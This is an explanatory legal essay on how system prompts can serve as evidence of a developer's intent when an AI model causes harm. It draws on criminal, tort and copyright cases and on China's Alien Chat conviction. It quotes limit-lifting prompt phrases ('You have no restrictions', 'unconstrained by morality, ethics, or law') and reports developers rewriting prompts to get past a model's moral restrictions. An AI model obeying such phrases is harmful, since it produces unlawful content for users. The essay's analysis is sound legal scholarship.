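# System prompts as evidence of a developer's intent when an AI model causes harm

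## What a system prompt is and what the law means by intent

A system prompt is a set of written instructions given to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, before any user's message. These instructions shape all the model's replies. A company that wants a model to work as a travel agent, a tutor or a fictional companion usually writes a few pages of instructions in ordinary prose and places them at the start of every conversation. Users normally don't see them.

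When such a model causes harm, the system prompt may be the only place where a person wrote down in advance how the model should behave. Prosecutors, claimants and journalists therefore read it for signs of what its author meant, as Chinese prosecutors did in the case of the companion app Alien Chat. A system prompt is hardest to interpret when it contains a permissive instruction, such as "Nothing is off limits", which lifts limits or invites unrestricted behaviour without ordering a particular harmful act. Whether its author intended a crime depends partly on how models respond to such instructions and partly on what counts as intent under the applicable law.

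### How a system prompt works

Each time a user sends a message, the application sends the model a single document, with the system prompt at the top, the conversation so far beneath it and the new message at the end. The model generates a reply by predicting what comes next, one fragment at a time. It retains none of the document afterwards, so the application sends the whole text again on the next turn.

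In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) collected 407 system prompts from 62 companies and sorted the words by function. About 58% concerned tools and operating procedures, and about 5% concerned safety. Among lines with emphatic wording (NEVER, CRITICAL and the like), rules about tool use outnumbered rules about harmful content by 11 to one. Their automatic classifier got only 35 of 48 test passages right, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is wide. It is therefore ordinary for a prompt to contain little about harm, and this proves little about its author. A sentence that explicitly removes limits is more unusual.

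The model developer, which trains the underlying model, may write some of the instructions. The app developer, which builds a product on that model, writes the rest. Sometimes one company is both. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public rules for model behaviour, ranks instructions by source in a "chain of command". Root rules come only from the document itself, and nobody can override them. System messages, which only OpenAI may write, rank next, followed by the app developer's messages, the user's messages, and defaults that context is enough to override. OpenAI calls an app developer's prompt a "developer message", but most other people call it a system prompt. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

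App developers may not know that OpenAI has placed a message above theirs, and users may not know about either message. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) points out that a reply can therefore reflect instructions from several parties who cannot see one another's text. The defendant may not have written the instruction that led the model to cause harm.

Training happens before any prompt is written and sets the numerical weights that determine how a model responds to text. A prompt does not change those weights. Anthropic, for instance, trains its Claude models with a long statement of values, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), and wants them to put safety and ethics ahead of helpfulness when these conflict. Filters are separate programs that scan a user's message or the model's reply and can block it whatever the prompt contains. An app developer who writes "you have no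 restrictions" therefore removes only the restrictions she was permitted to change.

Models follow prompts because their developers train them to, but the training is imperfect. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" its rules, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news report, found the same admission in the October 2026 version. Models tend to follow prompts less reliably in long conversations, under complicated instructions and when the prompt assigns a personality, according to research collected in *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026). *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested a system prompt that urged the model to follow instructions better and found no improvement. By contrast, *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that Claude's published prompts greatly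 reduced certain faults left over from training, though they did not remove them. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers and found this kind of disagreement throughout.

A model can also overreact to a system prompt. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for app developers, says that even one sentence assigning a role changes a model's behaviour and tone. Anthropic also warned that its Opus 4.5 and 4.6 models responded more strongly to system prompts than their predecessors, so forceful wording written for an older model might make a newer one "overtrigger", for example by using a tool too often. Because the same text can have a different effect after an upgrade, anyone asking what an author expected a sentence to do needs to find out which model she was writing for.

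In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) put 100 questions to 17 open models under 20 system prompts and measured, layer by layer, how far each prompt changed the model's internal activity compared with no prompt. Averaged over the 14 smaller models, persona instructions appreciably changed 50.3% of layers. Safety instructions changed 7.3%, which was statistically no more than bland filler did. The sentence "You have no restrictions" produced nearly the same pattern across layers as the safety instructions. Usama and Chang overstate this result when they call the two "computationally indistinguishable", because their measure records where activity changes and by how much, but not in which direction. A push towards refusal and a push away from it could therefore look alike. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, and none was a frontier model. Even so, the result is a reason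 not to assume that the most alarming sentence in a prompt had the largest effect on the model, since a persona instruction, such as the one they tested telling the model to be a grumpy old man, might have changed more.

### Configuring and directing

Directing a model means telling it to do a particular act, such as writing a letter or deleting a file, whereas configuring it means setting its goals, limits or character in advance. The particular acts of a configured model then depend on what users ask for and how the model responds.

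Intent is easier to infer from a direction than from a configuration, because a direction states the act to be done. A configuration leaves the specific act to be decided later, usually by someone its author does not know and increasingly by the model as well. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the announcement of the October 2026 revision, describes an aim of training models to use judgment in situations their instructions do not address. Even more is left open when the model is an agent, meaning that it takes actions with tools, such as running code or publishing posts, over many steps. The agent's operator, the person or body that starts it and can stop it, may approve a goal and learn of the steps only afterwards.

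A system prompt can sometimes be nearly as specific as a direct order. Suppose a prompt says, "Whenever a user names a debtor, write that person a threat of violence." The author wrote it in advance and knows none of the debtors, but she has specified the act about as fully as an order would. Her purpose still counts even though it depends on a user naming a debtor. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template criminal statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for US legislatures to adopt, a conditional purpose is still a purpose unless the condition removes the harm that the offence exists to prevent. A permissive instruction is much less specific. It names no victim or occasion, so a court has to look elsewhere for evidence of the author's purpose, if there was one.

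### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

The Code has force only where a legislature enacts it, as New Hampshire did in the New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*. Its definitions of mental states have nonetheless been its most significant influence on American criminal law, according to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022). There are four of them:

- **Purpose.** A person acts with purpose towards a result when causing it is her "conscious object".
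- **Knowledge.** She is aware that the result is "practically certain" to follow from what she does.
- **Recklessness.** She consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and in doing so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave in her situation.
- **Negligence.** She should have been aware of such a risk and was not. The failure must again be a gross one, so criminal negligence takes more than the ordinary carelessness that supports a civil claim.

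Under the Code, "intentionally" means only "purposely". Someone who was practically certain of a harm but did not want it acted knowingly, not intentionally. Where an offence specifies no mental state, recklessness is enough. The Code applies these tests to each element of an offence separately, so the author of a prompt may know exactly what kind of text her app produces but be only reckless about what happens to the people who receive it.

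When a user commits the crime and the app developer only supplied the means, US criminal law generally requires proof that the developer acted with the purpose of helping. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a practitioners' guide to criminal liability for generative AI, compares two prosecutions to show what counts as purpose. Managers of Backpage, a classified-advertising site, edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderation. Two of them pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more. FedEx kept shipping for online pharmacies after repeated official warnings that the trade was illegal, but it gave them the same service as everyone else, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. The guide concludes that knowing about a crime and being indifferent to it will rarely be enough, and that deliberately configuring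 a model to get round safety filters would be strong evidence of purpose. The conclusion is plausible, but the FedEx case is weak support for it because the prosecutors never explained why they dropped the case and no court ruled on the point.

Prosecutors can also charge an app developer for her own recklessness without proving that she wanted to help a criminal. Warnings matter a great deal in such cases. After a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide, arguing that executives knew of the defect, but the jury acquitted the company. In the California case *People v. Knoller* (2007), a woman's dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 earlier incidents and many explicit warnings. The state's Supreme Court held that murder by implied malice requires awareness of endangering another person's life, "no more, and no less". According to Just Security's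 guide, a model developer would probably need to have ignored similarly specific warning signs.

An author who chooses not to check a fact may still be found to have known it, under a doctrine called wilful blindness. The Code treats a person as knowing a fact if she was aware of a high probability that it existed, unless she actually believed that it did not. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court used a somewhat different test that required deliberate steps to avoid confirming the fact. Switching off the logs after the first serious complaint could well count as such a step. But the Code's rule covers only facts that already exist. It can establish that an author knew users were sending threats, but for future harm the test is still whether she was practically certain it would occur.

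### Intent in tort law and in China

Tort law, which governs civil claims for compensation, gives "intent" a wider meaning. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, a person intends a consequence if she acts to produce it or knows that it is substantially certain to result. The standard teaching case is *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), in which a five-year-old boy moved a chair and a woman fell trying to sit on it. The Washington Supreme Court asked whether he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been, even if he did not want her to fall.

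This test works poorly for an app with a million users, because its developer may be quite sure that someone will be harmed, just as a car maker is. A comment in the Restatement would limit the test to cases where the harm will fall on a particular victim or on someone in a small group in one locality. Harm that is only statistically certain would then fall under negligence and product liability rather than the intentional torts.

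Article 14 of China's Criminal Law treats a crime as intentional when the offender clearly knows that her act will have a harmful result for society and either hopes for that result or allows it to happen. Chinese lawyers call allowing the result indirect intention, and it counts fully as intent. Under Article 15, by contrast, someone who foresaw the result but trusted too readily that she could avoid it was only negligent. A developer who left a content filter running can argue that she expected it to catch the worst outputs and so was only negligent, but that argument is hard to make if she removed the filter after complaints arrived. Much of what the Model Penal Code would class as recklessness falls under intent in China, so a finding of intent in one system may not carry over to the other. Some recent statutes on AI add intent tests of their own.

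### Whose mind counts when a company acts

A company has no mind of its own, but the law can attribute an employee's intent to it. In *New York Central v. United States* (1909), the US Supreme Court held that a corporation can be criminally liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. A court can therefore treat an engineer's purpose in writing a line of a system prompt as the company's purpose.

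In practice, the relevant knowledge and intent may be spread across several employees. One writes "nothing is off limits", another reads the complaints, and a third sets the growth target that led someone to relax the prompt. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed jurors to add together what different employees knew. Establishing a shared purpose this way is harder, because three people who each know a fragment may have no common aim. That is one reason internal messages about a prompt tend to be more useful evidence than the prompt itself.

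### Intending a harm and foreseeing it

Moral philosophy also distinguishes purpose from knowledge. In the usual example, one wartime pilot bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will kill civilians next door, and another bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale, killing the same number. According to the doctrine of double effect, the first pilot may have acted permissibly if enough was at stake, but the second did not, because he used the deaths as his means. A rough test is whether the plan would have failed if the civilians had survived. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), disputes that intention usually determines whether an act is permissible. He thinks it matters more to what the act reveals about the person, and so to blame.

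The test distinguishes an app developer who sells an uninhibited tool for novelists, foreseeing that a few customers will misuse it, from someone who sells threats. Only the app developer's plan can succeed without any misuse.

Moral blame can be greater or less than legal intent would suggest. An app developer who never thinks about victims because she does not care about them has not consciously disregarded a risk, so under the Code she may be negligent at most. Many people would think worse of her than of a developer who worried about the risk for weeks and then took it, although only the second developer was reckless. A company can also owe damages for an employee's mistake even when its managers did everything that anyone could reasonably ask.

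### The prompt as a document

A system prompt shows exactly how the instructions were worded. If the company kept proper records, they also show who wrote the prompt, when, and what it replaced. *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) adds that a version history can expose gaps between what a company promised in public and what it did. Edits are often the most useful part of the record. A company may have left out a prohibition on threats simply because it wrote the prompt in haste, but it would need to explain why it deleted one two days after a complaint about threats.

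Using a system prompt as evidence of intent depends on having the right text. Prompts can change quickly, as Lawfare has noted, and many in circulation are leaks. Patsakis and colleagues could not verify whether the 376 leaked or reconstructed prompts in their collection were accurate, complete or correctly dated. They also compared five prompts that Anthropic had published with leaked versions for the same models. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words, with about a third on safety. The leaked ones averaged 20,215 words, with about 9% on safety, and four of the five contained most of the published text. If the leaks are accurate, someone who read only the published version would get a skewed impression of what the whole prompt was for.

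A prompt cannot prove how the product behaves. Neumann and colleagues warn that a regulator who checks wording ends up certifying "intent rather than performance", and that a company could write a faultless prompt while using further training to push the model the other way. A faultless prompt is therefore weak evidence of innocence. To find out how a sentence in the prompt affected the model's behavior, somebody has to run the same version of the model many times with and without that sentence, on the kind of request that led to the harm. If the app developer ran such a test before release, the results also show what she knew.

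### An invented case: the threatening letter

Suppose a letter-writing app has this system prompt: "You are a ghostwriter. Write whatever the user asks for. Nothing is off limits." A user asks for a letter telling his former business partner that the partner's house will burn unless he pays. The model writes it and the user posts it. The user clearly meant to threaten his former partner, but the app developer's intent is in doubt. Later versions of this example use the same prompt.

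In the mildest version, she built the app for crime novelists who had complained that other tools refused to write convincing villains. It did not occur to her that anyone would post the results, so she acted without purpose, knowledge or conscious disregard of a risk. The remaining questions are whether she should have thought of it, and if so, whether her failure was gross enough to be criminal or only careless enough for a civil claim.

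Now suppose a tester had told her, "people will use this on their exes", two recipients of real threats had since written to her, and she changed nothing because refusals drove subscribers away. That looks like recklessness under the Model Penal Code. A Chinese court could find that she allowed the harm, and so acted with indirect intention, unless she can show that she honestly counted on something to prevent it, such as the model developer's filter.

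Suppose next that her logs show users pasting in real names and addresses every week, and she stops opening the logs. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a court may now treat her as knowing that customers are using the app for threats. She is also virtually certain that more letters will follow, but she has no idea who will receive them, so under the Restatement's comment she would probably not be liable for an intentional tort. She knows she is helping the user commit his crime and does not care, but on Just Security's reading of the cases, that still falls short of purpose.

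In the worst version, she advertises on a forum for illegal moneylenders, promises "letters that get paid", and tests several prompts to see which produces the most frightening drafts. She wants the threats because they are what she is selling. The advertisement and the test results are evidence that "Nothing is off limits" has become part of her method for producing them.

The model's behavior could also vary without changing her purpose in the worst version. If the model would have written the same letter without the sentence, a prosecutor could not say that the sentence caused the letter and would have to rely on the rest of what she did. If the model refused her moneylenders every time, there would be no letter, and she could be charged with attempt at most.

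## Earlier rulings on people who programmed the conduct in advance

Courts had to infer intent from software long before anyone wrote a system prompt. Some cases involved traders who used programs to buy and sell, and others involved companies that gave the public tools that many people used to break the law. The defendant had usually chosen the program's rules weeks or months before the harm occurred, so judges had to work out what the defendant had wanted or known from those rules and from any statements about them.

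### Reading purpose from a trading program

Michael Coscia, an American commodities trader, went to prison for spoofing, a way of misleading other traders about supply or demand. A 2010 federal statute defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution", so the prosecution had to prove what Coscia intended when his program placed each order, even though it placed them too fast for him to follow. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld his conviction and 36-month sentence in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017).

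In one copper trade, Coscia's software offered five contracts for sale at 32755 (in the exchange's price units), slightly above the market. It then placed large orders to buy at 32740, 32745 and 32750, which made demand appear to be rising, and the five contracts sold at his price. Next the software reversed the process. It placed an order to buy five contracts at 32750 and offered 184 for sale at 32770 and then 32765, which made copper seem plentiful, and the price fell. Once Coscia had his five contracts, the software cancelled the large orders. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. In roughly ten weeks of 2011, he placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million.

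Coscia commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, from a programmer named Jeremiah Park, who testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. Park designed the large orders so that other traders would rarely be able to accept them. The software cancelled large orders after a set time (usually milliseconds), if anyone accepted part of one, or once the small order had gone through completely.

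These conditions make little sense for someone who wants to trade. A trader who wants to buy 50 contracts is normally pleased when somebody sells him ten, but Coscia's software then withdrew the order for the other 40. The small orders had no such conditions. When the market regulator's officials asked him about the difference, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he added that he had been limiting his risk, which he thought was common sense.

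Coscia's trading record fitted the design. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of his small orders resulted in a trade, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. The gap mattered more than the low figure because, as his lawyers pointed out, high-frequency traders cancel about 98% of their orders anyway. A compliance director at another exchange testified that traders normally used orders of roughly one size with one cancellation rate, and that Coscia was the only person his team had looked at who had a separate rate for each of two sizes. Only 0.57% of Coscia's large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of large orders from other high-frequency traders.

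Coscia argued that his orders were real because anyone quick enough could have accepted them, and at times they exposed him to as much as $50 million of risk. The Seventh Circuit replied that a real order can still create a false impression of the market. It also distinguished his orders from lawful ones that lapse if some later event occurs, because he had intended from the start always to cancel. That distinction is less clear than the court suggested, since his cancellations also depended on later events, although one of those events, the passing of a few milliseconds, was certain to happen.

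The judges asked only whether a rational jury could have convicted on all the evidence, and they wrote that no single piece of it would necessarily have been enough. The jury had the cancellation rules, Park's account of what Coscia had asked for, and the trading record, all of which supported a finding of intent. The ruling therefore does not establish that design alone can prove intent.

### Building a tool for someone else

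Park was a witness at Coscia's trial, but in a later spoofing case the programmer was the defendant. In February 2018, prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, the founder of a small software company, with conspiracy and two counts of spoofing, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar*. He had built a trading program for Navinder Sarao, a London trader linked to the 2010 "flash crash" on Wall Street. Sarao had already pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions*, so there was little doubt that spoofing had occurred.

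Prosecutors told the jury that Thakkar had known exactly what he was doing. Midway through the trial, the judge threw out the conspiracy charge, ruling that prosecutors had offered no evidence from which jurors could find that Thakkar and Sarao had conspired, according to Steptoe's *Law360 Quotes Stacie Hartman on Spoofing Prosecutions*. He let the jury decide whether Thakkar had aided and abetted Sarao. That depended mainly on whether Thakkar knew that Sarao would use the software to spoof, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The firm also reported that the jurors could not agree, with ten of the 12 favouring acquittal, and that the judge dismissed the case after the Justice Department asked him to in April 2019.

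Prosecutors lacked convincing proof that Thakkar shared or knew of his customer's plan. Coscia had ordered the software for his own use, so its features were evidence of what he wanted. Thakkar's program was built for Sarao, and its features showed what Sarao wanted, so to convict Thakkar the jury had to be sure that he understood what they were for. Because the case ended without a verdict on those counts, it set no rule about how much a programmer must know, but it shows how hard a programmer's knowledge is to prove, even after the customer has confessed.

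An app developer who writes a prompt to produce threats that she will send herself is in Coscia's position, while one who sells her app to people who send threats is closer to Thakkar's. The company that trained the model is one step further removed from the threats and often knows nothing about the developer's customers.

### Whose knowledge counts, and when

A program can also follow its rules exactly and produce a result that nobody planned. This happened on the night of 19 April 2017 at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. B2C2, a trading firm, used software there that set its prices based on other orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who had designed almost all of the software, realised that it would stop working if there were too few orders, so he gave it a fallback price of ten bitcoin for each ether it sold. The market rate that April was about 0.04 bitcoin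 per ether.

Six days earlier, Quoine had changed some passwords but had not updated its own pricing program, which normally generated most of the orders on the exchange. The number of orders gradually fell. Quoine's system then calculated that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was Boonen's fallback. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

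Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake. In Singapore a contract is void if one side knew that the other was mistaken about a fundamental term. A court may also set a contract aside if one side should have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably. But no one at B2C2 knew about these trades when they took place, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge to examine.

In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges held that the relevant knowledge was that of the programmer, Boonen. His software was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. The majority reasoned that they could therefore work back from the output to the person who had chosen the rules. They would consider what he knew from when he wrote the program until the contract was made. If he, or whoever was running the software, learned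 of a mistake during that period and left the program on to profit from it, the court would count that knowledge too.

The majority did not require Boonen to have foreseen the particular accident, because "programmers are not expected to be prophets." They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a person acting under a mistake would accept his price, and whether he had set it to exploit such people. The trial judge had found that he had not. The fallback price kept the software running and protected B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and Boonen had already lowered it twice, from "a very high number" to 50 bitcoin and then to ten. He knew that the exchange might run out of orders, but he did not think there was a real possibility of anyone trading at that price. The judge concluded that his choice was opportunistic but not sinister. The majority accepted those findings,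 and B2C2 won on the contract. They also thought that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract, and that this alone would have defeated the stricter version of Quoine's defence.

Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He thought the majority's test was almost impossible to meet, because a programmer would have to either predict a specific accident or believe that only a mistake could ever lead to a trade at his price. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening that night would have thought. The answer was easy, because B2C2 had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, and a court should be able to undo an obvious malfunction as long as no third party suffered. The majority thought it artificial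 to imagine a human review that both sides had chosen to do without. They read the same email as a sign of Boonen's innocence, since a man who had planned to exploit a breakdown was unlikely to report it.

Lord Mance's approach seems fairer for deciding who should keep the money. It is much less useful for finding out what Boonen intended, because it would lead to the same result whether he had set the price innocently or as a trap. Coscia is a better comparison on intent. Both men gave their software a strange-looking rule, but Boonen could explain the honest purpose of his, and a judge who had heard him questioned believed the explanation. A permissive instruction raises the same question of whether its author had an honest purpose. The app developer who wrote "Nothing is off limits" for crime novelists has a similar explanation, and drafts and messages from the time may support it.

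### Products that customers misuse

Most app developers supply a product and leave other people to decide what to do with it. In a similar copyright case in 1984, the US Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for selling video recorders, although the company knew some buyers would copy programmes illegally. A court could not presume that a company intended infringement merely because it sold a product with substantial lawful uses and knew some people would misuse it.

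Grokster and StreamCast, which distributed free file-sharing software, relied on the Sony decision when film studios and other copyright owners sued them. They lost in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). The Supreme Court held that a company is liable for its users' infringement, under a rule known as inducement, if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" and shows that object through its statements or other active steps. The Court explained that the Sony decision prevented courts from presuming intent but did not require them to ignore actual evidence of it.

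The Court singled out three kinds of evidence. The most direct was that both companies pursued former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that copyright owners had already sued. One advertisement drafted for StreamCast asked, "When the lights went off at Napster ... where did the users go?" StreamCast's chief technology officer had written, "The goal is to get in trouble with the law and get sued", adding that this was the best way to get into the news. The second was that neither company had tried to develop filters to reduce illegal copying. The third was that both earned their money from advertising, so their income grew with use of the software, and most of that use was illegal.

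The last two kinds of evidence could support a finding of intent, but neither could establish it on its own. Many honest businesses earn more when people use their products more, and the Court accepted that the advertising model alone would not prove intent. It took a similar view of the missing filters, explaining in a footnote that, without other evidence of intent, a company whose product had substantial lawful uses could not be liable merely for failing to prevent infringement. Otherwise every manufacturer would in effect have a duty to police its customers, and the protection Sony had won would mean very little. But StreamCast went beyond inaction when it turned down another company's offer to help monitor infringement and blocked the internet addresses of organisations it believed were monitoring its network.

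The ruling is also relevant to documents that customers never see, which usually include system prompts. StreamCast objected, in effect, that some of the most damaging advertisements were only proposals. The Court answered that whether the company had sent them did not matter, because their main value was to prove its purpose in its own words. A system prompt could serve as evidence in the same way. "Nothing is off limits" would be harder to use this way because it identifies no unlawful purpose, whereas StreamCast's papers referred constantly to Napster.

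Without those papers the outcome would have been uncertain. In concurring opinions available from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, six justices split evenly over whether the software itself passed the Sony test. Justice Breyer's group thought it did, because about 10% of the files appeared to be lawful and the figure for Sony's recorders had been about 9%. Justice Ginsburg's group found the evidence of lawful use too weak. All nine justices agreed about inducement.

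The Supreme Court returned to the subject on 25 March 2026 in *Cox v. Sony*. Cox, an internet provider, had received more than 160,000 notices accusing its subscribers of sharing music illegally, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Cox had warned and suspended some subscribers, but a jury still awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider is liable for a user's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A copyright owner can show this intent only by proving that the provider induced the infringement or sold "a service tailored to infringement".

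Knowing about copyright infringement and taking "insufficient action to prevent it" is not enough for contributory liability, Justice Thomas wrote in a passage quoted in IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026). According to Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), all nine justices agreed on the result but only seven joined his opinion, which seems to have abandoned an older rule that knowledge plus a material contribution could be enough. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, would have left open more grounds for liability.

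Suppose customers of the ghostwriting app use it to copy other people's novels, and the app developer ignores the novelists' complaints. After *Cox*, ignoring them would probably not make her liable for her customers' infringement, but advertising the app with "Get any bestseller free" probably would. The prompt might matter more under the other branch of the test, which covers services tailored to infringement. A general-purpose model has many lawful uses, but an app developer could tailor it to infringement by instructing it only to reproduce whichever copyrighted novel the user names.

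*Cox* is a limited guide to AI cases because it concerns civil liability for users' copyright infringement, and courts need not apply it to threats or other crimes. The company Cox also only carried its subscribers' data, whereas a language model composes the text itself. A copyright owner could therefore sue the app developer for direct infringement, a claim that *Cox* did not address.

### Fixed programs and language models

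The software in all these cases followed fixed rules. A language model may give different replies to the same prompt, and the person who wrote the prompt cannot work out in advance what they will be. *Quoine* is the hardest of these rulings to extend to language models, because the majority relied on the software's determinism to justify considering the programmer's state of mind. The trial judge in that case had expected the law to develop further for AI that might be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on the case, explains that each step a fixed program takes is attributable to a decision by its programmer, which is not true of many systems that learn from data.

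Coscia's software cancelled an order because Park, at Coscia's request, had written a rule for cancelling it. A model's response to "Nothing is off limits" depends on its training, which another company usually carried out. This is a bigger difference than the randomness of a model's replies. Some models have a setting that makes their replies nearly identical from one run to the next, but even then the app developer would not have chosen the reply she kept getting.

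A system prompt is therefore more like Coscia's request to Park than the program Park wrote, because the prompt and the request both use ordinary language and leave the details to the recipient. The words "like a decoy" were strong evidence of what Coscia wanted, although nobody could have deduced the three cancellation rules from them. A prompt can likewise be good evidence of what its author wanted but a poor guide to what the model will do. Park could tell the jury how he had understood the request, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour would be much less reliable, so a court would have to depend on repeated tests.

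Some prompts would still allow the kind of reasoning used to convict Coscia. Suppose the ghostwriting prompt also said, "If a draft contains no threat, rewrite it until it does." That rule has no obvious purpose unless the app developer wants threats. It would not help her much if the model sometimes failed to follow the rule. The Seventh Circuit held that Coscia's scheme was still fraudulent even though a few of his large orders resulted in trades.

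Unpredictable behaviour makes knowledge harder to prove than purpose. Someone who tries to cause harm acts with purpose even if the chance of success is small, as when a sniper fires at a distant target. Knowledge requires practical certainty, which can depend on the number of requests. If the ghostwriting app produces a real threat in one of every 1,000 requests, the app developer has no reason to expect one from any particular request. But over 10,000 independent requests, the chance of at least one threat is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. If she knows the rate, she can be practically certain that her app will write a threat for somebody.

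In *Quoine*, the majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal thought that a programmer's knowledge was most definite when he wrote the code. A developer who writes a system prompt may understand it better after a month of reading the replies, and may learn only after release how often the model responds in a given way. For prompts, the later part of the period the court examined would therefore often matter most.

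There was also little doubt in *Quoine* about whose state of mind to examine, because Boonen had designed nearly the whole system. With a language model, the relevant knowledge may be split between two companies. The model developer may know that a certain kind of instruction makes the model dangerous, but not that an app developer, unaware of the danger, has used it. The majority's rule does not specify whether a court should combine the two companies' knowledge.

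## The Alien Chat and Yuyao convictions in China

In September 2025, a court in Shanghai sentenced two people to prison over obscene material that an AI chatbot had written to its users. They ran Alien Chat, an app in which customers talked with fictional companions, and the court treated phrases from the app's system prompt as evidence of their intent. In June 2026, a court in Yuyao, in nearby Zhejiang province, sentenced six people over a similar product. Both courts held that the app developers had produced the obscene material, even though foreign companies had trained the language models and the material appeared only in response to users.

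Chinese newspapers gave the Alien Chat defendants different aliases, so here "the first developer" means the one sentenced to four years and "the second developer" means the one sentenced to 18 months.

### The app and the sampled chats

Work on Alien Chat began in May 2023, and the app reached major platforms the following month. According to the China Daily report *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026), it was marketed to young people as a source of intimacy, companionship and emotional support. By April 2024 it had more than 116,000 registered users, including 24,000 who paid, and had collected over 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000) in membership fees. That month, after users reported the app to the authorities, police arrested both developers and the service stopped.

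Police assessors then examined 12,495 chat segments from 150 randomly chosen paying users. They classified 3,618 of them (29%), from the chats of 141 of the 150 users, as obscene, according to the Yangtse Evening Post's (扬子晚报) *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026).

The defence could point out that most of the segments were not obscene, which fits a companion app that sometimes strayed into sex. The prosecution could reply that 94% of the sampled customers had at least one obscene exchange, which makes it hard to blame a few unusual users. The sample covered only paying users, about a fifth of those registered. Press reports do not explain how long a segment was, or whether the assessors counted obscene words typed by users.

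### What the district court read as intent

The Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai found that the developers had written and revised system prompts to get past the model's moral restrictions, so that it could keep sending users obscene text. Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, quotes two phrases that the court took as evidence of the developers' intent: "explicit sexual content is allowed" and "can be unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". The first developer's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, disclosed a longer line to the South China Morning Post (*Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*). The line told the model that, because the interaction was a mature one, "explicit language, graphic violence, dark topics and explicit sexual content are expected".

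These instructions are permissive, since none of them orders the model to write a particular sexual scene. But the phrase about explicit sexual content names the kind of material at issue in the prosecution, so its author could not easily claim that no one had thought of such material.

The phrase about morality, ethics and law is probably weaker evidence, although it sounds worse. In the English translation it has no subject, so it is unclear whether the model, a character or the story "can be unconstrained". If the sentence was about characters, it may have meant only that a fictional gangster could break the law. The judges could check this against the whole prompt, but newspaper readers cannot. Zhou's line is also ambiguous. "Expected" goes further than "allowed", because it makes explicit scenes a normal part of the conversation. But the line groups them with violence and dark topics,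 a list that would suit a horror story as well as pornography.

The court also relied on the developers' practice of ranking the most popular characters and rewarding their creators, which helped the app spread. This shows that they wanted more users, as nearly every app developer does. The evidence of intent would be much stronger if the most sexual characters had topped the rankings or earned the largest rewards, but the press reports do not say whether they did.

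The developers also had a review process, but it covered only the characters' background descriptions, not the conversations between users and the model. The court held that this breached the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services, China's 2023 rules for chatbots and similar products. The review can be read as evidence for or against intent. It suggests that the developers knew some content needed checking, which makes their failure to check the conversations harder to excuse. But people who wanted as much obscenity as possible would have had little reason to review anything, except for show.

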